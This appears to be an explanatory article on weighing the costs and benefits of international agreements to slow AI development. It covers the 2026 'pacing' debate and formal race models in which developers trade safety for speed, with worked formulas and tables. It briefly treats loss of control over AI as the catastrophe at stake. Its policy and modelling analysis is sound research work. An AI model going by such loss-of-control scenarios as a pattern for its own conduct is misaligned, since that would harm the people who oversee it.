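# Explicit cost-benefit and expected-value analyses of international AI agreements

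## What a calculation about an AI agreement has to include

An international AI agreement is any arrangement between states that limits AI development. It might cap the computing power developers can use to train a system, require tests of one model before work starts on a stronger one, or stop development altogether. A cost-benefit analysis estimates the harm such an agreement would prevent and the losses it would cause, then compares them in the same units. Governments have long done this for dams, vaccines and air-pollution rules. AI is a harder case because the main benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe that has never happened, and the main loss would be a longer wait for future cures and economic growth.

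The question became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. "Pacing" means developing AI more slowly than full speed. It can include a pause, which stops capability research while safety research may continue, but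 Amodei does not want one. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's later, more detailed plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants, but not start-ups, can afford. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the call for pacing may be sincere but thought it would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium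 would make the country lose its edge over China. Chinese experts cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

A calculation should include the objections about a plan's effects, such as enriching incumbents or giving a rival the lead, whether or not anyone intended those effects. The proposer's motive is not itself a cost. It matters mainly for judging how far to trust the inputs, since AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own systems.

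### The general formula

In words, an agreement is worth having if the catastrophe it can be expected to prevent outweighs what it costs. In symbols:

**Net value = (P₀ − P₁) × L − (D + V + H)**

P₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the agreement, and P₁ is the probability with it. "Catastrophe" means human extinction or a loss of comparable size within a stated period. Authors differ on what counts, so one author's 10 percent may not mean the same as another's. L is the size of the loss from a catastrophe. D is the loss from delay, meaning the benefits of AI that come later or never. V is the loss from verification, which includes spending on inspectors and monitoring equipment and the exposure of secrets during inspections. H is the harm that the agreement itself does, for instance by sheltering a few large companies from competition or by creating a regulator whose powers a government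 could abuse. Each harm should be counted only once. If an agreement drives research into hiding and so makes catastrophe more likely, that effect belongs in P₁ and not also in H.

Most of the disagreement is about the difference between P₀ and P₁. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make AI's risks very small, and rejects the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, P₀ and P₁ would be equal, and an agreement could only delay the risk. He wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

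The length of delay needed depends heavily on how much risk each year removes. Suppose P₀ is 10 percent. If each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk, two years bring it down to 6.4 percent. If each year removes only a twentieth, two years bring it down to 9 percent, and reaching 6.4 percent takes almost nine years. The United States could perhaps manage the shorter delay alone. Lifland argues that its lead over China is far too short for the longer one, and concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement.

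The loss from delay, D, is just as uncertain. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case each year of delay would mean lives lost. But the length of the delay depends on what the agreement restricts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes a narrow meaning for it. Once automated AI research crossed a defined danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. D could therefore be small for a narrow agreement and enormous for a complete stop, so a calculation has to specify which kind of agreement it covers.

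### The baseline and the average outcome

The baseline, described by P₀, is what would happen without the agreement. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline, and nobody can observe it once an agreement is in force. It includes changes that would occur without the agreement, which would not necessarily lead to an all-out race. Some slowing had already begun by the end of November 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic, according to VandeHei and Allen, had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. If an all-out race carries a 12 percent probability of catastrophe, voluntary restraint lowers it to 10 percent, and a treaty would lower it to 7 percent, then the treaty accounts for a reduction of three percentage points, not five.

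The baseline also depends on forecasts of AI progress, which conflict. Amodei wrote in September that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. IFP noted that independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

P₁ also needs care because an agreement can turn out in more than one way. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4 has an expected value of 60 − 20, or 40. P₁ is the same kind of average. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the parties keep the agreement, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent. In the other 25 percent of cases, one party cheats and the probability of catastrophe is 13 percent. This is above the 10 percent baseline because the cheat advances in secret while the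 honest party stands still. P₁ is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 13, or 7 percent.

That simple calculation separates compliance (whether the parties keep the agreement) from effectiveness (how much risk it removes if they do). A third factor is adoption, or whether the agreement comes into force at all. Someone who says that an AI treaty "would not work" may mean that it would fail on any of the three, and different evidence bears on each.

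### Danger that accumulates, benefits that fade

A hazard is the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month or year, if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to slightly less than 12 percent over a year, because each month's risk applies only if the world has survived the earlier months. The chance of surviving twelve months is 0.99^12, or about 88.6 percent, so the cumulative probability of catastrophe is about 11.4 percent. Over ten years, the same hazard produces a cumulative probability of about 70 percent, which may be intolerable even if the monthly risk seems tolerable.

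In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the hazard λ vary over time, so the probability of surviving to date t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ ds). This is the same multiplication of survival chances, carried out over very short intervals. In their model, the hazard is zero as long as the most capable AI system stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and does not fall as the gap widens. If a system is already above the threshold when a pause begins, it therefore continues to pose a risk until the threshold rises to its level.

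A state hazard is the danger from having a system of a given capability in use, while a step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system. A state hazard continues during a pause, though researchers have time to reduce it. A pause postpones a step hazard until development resumes. If the step carries a 10 percent risk in 2030 and would carry the same risk in 2040, a ten-year pause gives people ten more years before they face the risk but does not reduce it.

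The calculation has to cover a period that runs past the end of the agreement, or it will leave out the risk that comes afterward. If it measures risk only up to 2035, a pause that ends in 2036 looks almost perfectly safe.

Because benefits arrive at different dates, the calculation needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than present ones. At 3 percent a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as 74 today, and one that arrives in a century counts as 5. At 1 percent the figures are 90 and 37. A lower rate tends to strengthen the case for an agreement in two ways. Cures that come ten years late lose less of their value, so D shrinks, and the distant future that a catastrophe would destroy counts for more, so L grows. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower discount rate similarly favours pacing over racing among companies. Some philosophers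 object to any discounting of future people's welfare. Economists who do discount it disagree about the rate, and over a century the choice between 1 and 3 percent changes a benefit's present value sevenfold.

### How one input reverses the answer

In an invented example, everything that a catastrophe would destroy is worth 1,000 units, and the baseline probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. With compliance at 75 percent, P₁ is 7 percent, as above. The agreement therefore lowers the probability by three percentage points, which is worth 30 units. Delay takes away 15 units, verification 1 and the agreement's own harms 4, for a total of 20, so the net value is +10 units.

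Now change only the probability that the parties keep their word:

| Probability that the parties comply | Catastrophe probability with the agreement | Expected loss avoided | Costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7% | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 62.5% | 8% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 9% | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The break-even value of an input is the point at which the agreement stops being worth having, with the other inputs held fixed. For compliance, it is 62.5 percent here. A reader who thinks compliance could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent can still conclude that this agreement is worth having, while one whose range is 50 to 75 percent needs to find out whether compliance would exceed 62.5 percent. When inputs are this uncertain, the break-even value is often more useful than the net value.

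Every other input also has a break-even value. In the bottom row, where the agreement's costs exceed its benefits, one percentage point of the loss L must equal 20 units for the agreement to break even, so L must be 2,000 instead of 1,000. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and treaties could still disagree about whether to sign, because someone who counts only people who already exist (a person-affecting view) may find that doubling absurdly large, while someone who also counts future people (an impersonal view) may find it far too small.

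### Whose gain, and whose decision

Saying an agreement is "worth it" can mean that the world would gain from it, that a particular state should sign it, or that campaigning for it is a good use of effort. Showing that one of these is true does not establish the others.

The +10 in the example is the net value to the whole world. Suppose one state would bear a fifth of the avoided loss but two fifths of the costs, perhaps because its companies lead the industry. It would gain 6 units and bear costs of 8, so it does better to stay out, even though the world would gain if it joined. Conversely, two leading states might both gain from a deal that excludes everyone else, while the world as a whole loses. A state must also consider what the others will do if it refuses. This question is central to the July letter, whose signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive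 pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Slowing alone and slowing together are different policies with different baselines, and Johnson's warning about China is a much stronger objection to slowing alone.

Companies take an even narrower view. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took wider losses into account. Their results therefore show when self-interest is enough to slow a race, not how slow the race should be.

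The expected benefit of a campaign for an agreement is the world's gain from the agreement multiplied by how much the campaign raises the probability of adoption. Suppose each unit in the example is worth a trillion dollars, and a campaign raises the chance of adoption by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 10 units, or 10 billion dollars, far more than most campaigns cost. A low chance of adoption therefore does not by itself make a campaign pointless, and it does not affect whether the agreement would be good if states adopted it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the 2040 plan, told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that will probably not listen. But a campaign can also lead to policies it did not ask for. IFP worries that public alarm could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on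 new data centres, and a full estimate would subtract the expected harm from such measures.

### How much of the sum anyone has worked out

Few published studies evaluate an actual treaty text, with its definitions, inspection rules and penalties. Most model one part of the calculation. Fudenberg and Koh model how companies would choose their speed without a treaty. Economists who weigh growth against extinction usually assume a reduction in risk without asking which agreement could achieve it. The 2040 plan, known as Plan A, is more concrete, so forecasters can at least assign probabilities to it. For the probabilities, authors rely on expert surveys or their own judgement. IFP found some empirical support for one of the July letter's claims, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. It judged the other two claims, that this automation would pose serious risks and that an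 option to pace is a good response, "difficult to measure". These two claims correspond roughly to P₀ and the difference between P₀ and P₁.

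## Racing to the precipice: the first model of safety traded for speed

Part of the difference between P₀ and P₁ is the risk that developers add by hurrying to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how large that part could be under very simple assumptions. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued the working paper, *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, and later modellers have extended or disputed its model. The model assumes a safety–speed tradeoff, meaning that effort spent on safety slows a developer down.

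### The set-up

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **µ** is the weight of capability against safety. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point at most, so when µ is 10 skill settles nearly everything, and when µ is 0.1 recklessness does.
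- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 it does not care who succeeds. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of precaution. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

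A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, since cutting safety would gain it nothing. All the risk in the model therefore comes from the race. *Racing to the precipice* calculates this risk at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can profit by changing its own choice alone. The paper suggests that real teams might get there step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

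### Two teams, three states of knowledge

Suppose first that neither team knows how capable either of them is. This is less odd than it sounds. The authors pointed out that AI organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Being equally ignorant, both teams choose the same s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cut therefore gains it εse/µ. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster for no benefit, at a cost of ε/2. Gain and cost balance when

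**s = µ / 2e**

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rival's. It would have won with probability x/µ, so a cut of ε costs it εx/µ. A weak team has little to lose, since it will probably not be the one building the AI. The gain depends on how tightly the possible rivals are bunched. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability, so the cut lets the team overtake an extra ε/((1 − s′(x))µ) of possible rivals. Each overtaking is again worth s × e. Setting gain equal to cost gives se = x(1 − s′(x)), and the solution is

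**s(x) = x / (1 + e)**

again with a ceiling of 1. The stronger team always wins. Averaging over how strong the winner is likely to be gives a disaster probability of 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)), provided µ is below 1 + e.

If both capabilities are public, what matters is the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It gives up when these are equal, so the leader can afford

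**s = Δ / e**

up to a maximum of 1, and no more. Two evenly matched teams strip out nearly all their precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is e/µ − e²/(3µ²), as long as µ is at least e.

When e = 1 and µ = 1.5, teams that know neither team's capability both choose s = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/2. The winner's capability averages 1.0, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The gap averages 0.5, but the cap lowers average safety slightly, so the risk is about 52 percent.

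The general formulas in the paper give these risks when one input changes at a time:

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Reducing enmity or raising µ either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams raises the risk when information is absent or public, but can lower it when information is private. In that case, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

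Surprisingly, ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information, and it is often much safer. In the worked case, a team that knows its own strength chooses x/2, which reaches 0.75 only for the strongest possible team. Every other team therefore takes fewer precautions when it knows its strength than it would in ignorance. Letting rivals see each other's strength can then raise or lower the risk, depending on the inputs. Public information is riskier than private information in the first row of the table and safer in the second.

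### Luck, and what rivals should know

In that model the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a variable m, which the authors call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. The probability that state i wins is

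**e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))**

where k is capability minus safety and e is here the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners helps a state only if it changes who wins. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private information, but whether public information is safer than private now also depends on m. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. Public information lets a state discover that it is hopelessly behind and stop taking risks, or that it is nearly level and abandon caution. The second effect outweighs the first only in a highly decisive race.

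Their historical cases are suggestive. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The authors think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. But they chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

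This matters for an agreement because inspection makes capabilities public. In these models, the information does no harm if the agreement holds, but if it collapses, the parties go back to racing knowing much more about each other. Whether that makes the new race more dangerous than the first depends on how close they are and how decisive the race has become.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers run tests along the way, and a loser's test can go wrong too. The risk of disaster rises with the loser's share of the danger, partly because the loser is usually more reckless than the winner and partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

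### When waiting is an option

No one in the 2013 model can wait, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or hold off while they learn more about it. Knowledge has three levels, and each state has some chance of moving up a level each period. Deploying at the top level carries no risk of disaster. Below that level, a state runs a high risk if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a lower risk if it deploys a version one step behind its knowledge.

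If enmity is low enough, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and the risk is zero even without an agreement. Raising enmity never lowers the risk, as in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same in all three of their information conditions, which makes this the most durable of the original findings. They add that enmity can also be high without hatred, when the technology is so powerful that losing would badly damage a state's security.

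The finding that close races are the most dangerous is less robust. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with public information are most reckless when they are level. Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the state behind has a fair chance of winning with what it already has. That state gambles on technology it barely understands, but would have less reason to do so if it caught up and could get the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind is too weak to win even by neglecting safety, a gap is safer than a tie. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some behavioural support for this gambling by the side behind. Human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory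 game is very different from a government's decision, but the pattern at least does not depend on perfectly rational players.

Modest improvements in safety can increase the overall risk of disaster in the model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, one state starts a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent each time a state deploys it, both states hold back at first in the safest equilibrium. If safety research cuts that risk below 17 percent, both deploy immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Further safety improvements do reduce the total risk. The paper presents this effect as a possibility for researchers to bear in mind and does not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

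### More teams, or only two?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) challenges the 2013 warning about extra teams. It finds that whenever a team would gain less from winning than it would lose from a disaster, two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes them less reckless. Both the gain and the loss are measured relative to losing the race but surviving.

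The disagreement arises because the models differ on when a team's recklessness creates danger. In the 2013 model without information, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same ε/µ however many rivals it has. The added danger falls as teams join, because a team's recklessness matters only if it wins, and with n teams it wins only one time in n. In Polborn's model, the most reckless team sets the risk for everybody, whether it wins or not, so a team that exceeds its rivals' recklessness always bears the full danger. The advantage from a small cut in safety shrinks as teams join, because its effect on a team's chance of winning is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two teams and 0.16 for five.

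A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. The original finding therefore holds in the two newest models, but it depends on how danger adds up across developers, so whether an agreement that merged ten laboratories into two would help or do serious harm depends on the model.

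Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company's decision to build AI is therefore poor evidence that its leaders think the gamble is a good one, which matters when estimating P₀.

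### Dearer chips and subsidies

An agreement may restrict computing power instead of setting safety levels directly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer buys some and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = BXₚ^β, where Xₚ is the computing power that goes into it. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

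**s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ)**

where Xₛ is the computing power that goes into safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. (Here s can be any positive number, with odds of 3 meaning a 75 percent chance of no disaster.)

For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If developers respond to the higher price by halving both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by about 19 percent when θ is 1.5, because the systems are weaker and easier to control. When θ is 0.5, the odds get about 16 percent worse, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker systems. A cap on computing power is not the same as a price rise, but it raises the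 same question of whether safety or danger shrinks faster when developers have less to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend freely on safety. This agrees with the 2013 result that a wide, visible lead makes the leader careful. But a small subsidy can do harm, even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than the rest. The large-subsidy result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A leader that could keep earning more by building stronger systems would have a reason to keep improving performance.

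### What the race contributes to the value of an agreement

In the worked case, the race creates a 25 to 52 percent risk of disaster, and an agreement by both teams to keep to full safety (s = 1) would remove all of it. Both would want such an agreement. Without information, each team expects a payoff of 0.5 from the agreement and 0.375 from racing (a 50 percent chance of winning times a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster). Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals who reduce their enmity might be able to reach an agreement.

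The bargain would not enforce itself, though. If one team stays at s = 1 and the other secretly drops to 0.9, the second team wins 56 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.508. The gain is tiny, but once the first team responds in kind, each has a reason to go lower until both are back at 0.75. The 2013 model includes no inspectors, penalties or repeated dealings that might stop this. Whether states would keep such a bargain is a separate question that has to be analyzed using the states' own payoffs.

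The model also leaves out the costs of an agreement, so it can only make one look good. AI arrives whatever the teams do, and at no specified date, so slowing down delays no cures. D is therefore zero by construction, and V and H do not appear.

The percentages are also not estimates of the real danger. In the model, complete safety means zero risk, but a careful developer with no rivals might still fail to control a powerful AI, and ending the race would not remove that part of P₀. "Racing to the precipice" also gives no estimate of µ for AI. With two ignorant teams and enmity at 1, the risk is 75 percent if µ is 0.5 and zero if µ is 2.

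## AI companies that share the risk of disaster: two models from 2026

In the 2013 model, a team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what its rivals do. Real companies watch each other for years, and a disaster could ruin all of them, so they might slow down without any agreement. If so, the baseline is safer than the earlier race models suggest, and an agreement would add less. Two papers from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about whether companies would slow down on their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interest can keep two firms at a safe pace if the danger is high enough and neither can hide its progress for long. Gan finds that three laboratories would race through a very dangerous period unless a common rule bound them all or they published everything they learned.

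### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm's capability rises faster than the threshold at full speed and at the same rate at speed g. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

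Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

**e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)**

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. The number α measures how fast profit grows with a firm's own capability, and β how fast it shrinks as the rival improves. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm values its future profits at a discount rate r, weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

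A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever its rival does. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far above the threshold to go before stopping to wait. Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they start slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they start far above it, they keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and still be exposed to the danger for a long time. Firms that begin to worry about safety too late may therefore never slow down.

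The hazard may rise as the firms get further ahead of the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing hazard. For two level firms on the threshold, the value of each course per unit of current profit is then

**Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))**

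**Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)**

Pacing firms grow more slowly but face no hazard. Pacing is worth more whenever λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing 1/2.9, or 0.345. The break-even hazard is 0.5. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so these are not rates per month or year.)

Both firms would prefer to pace, but they may still race. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. A firm that slows from full speed to 0.5 gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time. If its rival slows too, the growth rate of its profits falls by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the rival keeps racing, it falls by 0.5 × 2, or 1.0. Slowing down avoids a hazard of 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if the rival slows too. In the paper's example, a leader is at the threshold and a rival slightly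 behind will race no matter what. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it stays at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races.

The two break-even points divide the possible hazards into three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and lasting joint pacing is not |
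| Between the two | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either is stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable, and racing at all times is not |

In the middle region, the firms need only a reason to trust each other's restraint, and a simple threat can provide one. Both firms keep to the threshold until one of them breaks it, after which both race forever. Neither firm gains by breaking it, and the arrangement needs no court or regulator.

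The low-hazard region is more troubling for a cost-benefit analysis. The hazard there is small compared with the firms' profits from growth, but it may not be small for anyone else. Firms that race forever under a positive hazard will eventually meet disaster, but they discount that loss heavily enough to prefer racing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. People outside the firms could lose far more than the firms gain, and only a rule imposed from outside would protect them.

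Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, since a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the two break-even points fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 is enough to rule out racing at all times. This result is more hopeful than Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology can tempt states to deploy it early. But if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and climbs gradually, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

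### How long a firm can hide its progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's capability at every moment. In practice, companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it, and a rival learns of the system only when the lag is over. A firm that breaks away in secret can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

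With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other inputs as before, their formula for the value of breaking away reduces to

**0.417 − 0.072 e^(−2.4L)**

With almost no lag, cheating yields 0.345, compared with 0.400 from pacing. The two are equal when the lag L is about 0.61, and at any longer lag cheating yields more than pacing. If the hazard is 0.6, close to the lower break-even point, pacing holds only up to a lag of about 0.09. Pacing holds at every lag if the hazard is above the upper break-even point, and at no lag if it is below the lower one.

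This is a reason to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei has proposed. Evaluators who report on unreleased systems shorten the lag, and so widen the range of hazards at which firms restrain themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more reckless. In their model, however, states choose only once, whereas here a firm can respond to what it sees, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. This version of the model also treats unreleased systems as posing no danger, which is generous because a company could lose control of a system it uses only internally.

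### Three laboratories in a takeoff

Gan studies a shorter and more specific stretch of development, the "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Three quantities change during this period.

A laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, however the laboratory divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

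Capability grows faster with more research computing power, but quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. AI systems also help with the research, which is ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff as at the start. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the index and about 3 for the second.

Safety knowledge, S, accumulates with time. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. The hazard in any month is

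**λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of advance] × e^(−S)**

where h is the state hazard and k the step hazard. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the catastrophe probability is 1 − e^(−H). "Catastrophe" here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI during the takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

In this model, a laboratory that slows down reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to the state hazard of that level. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the harm from longer exposure. If safety research yielded no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

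Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. This figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a strict safety regime would lower the probability to 40 percent. Gan assigns the 40 percent to a twelve-month pause and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research must reduce the hazard.

### Why each laboratory hurries

In one model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. If no catastrophe happens, each ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as one of these businesses. Arriving earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

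Suppose one of the three laboratories considers arriving a month later. Discounting would lower its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and its smaller chance of winning the prize would lower it by another 2.5 percent. Its own systems carry only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone would bring only a third of the safety that a month's delay by everyone would. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. A common rule would delay all three together, which would leave their odds of the prize unchanged and give each of them the full reduction in hazard. The industry as a whole should accept the delay if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, while the threshold for a laboratory acting alone is 33 times as high.

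Gan calculates what follows for the speed of development and the risk:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
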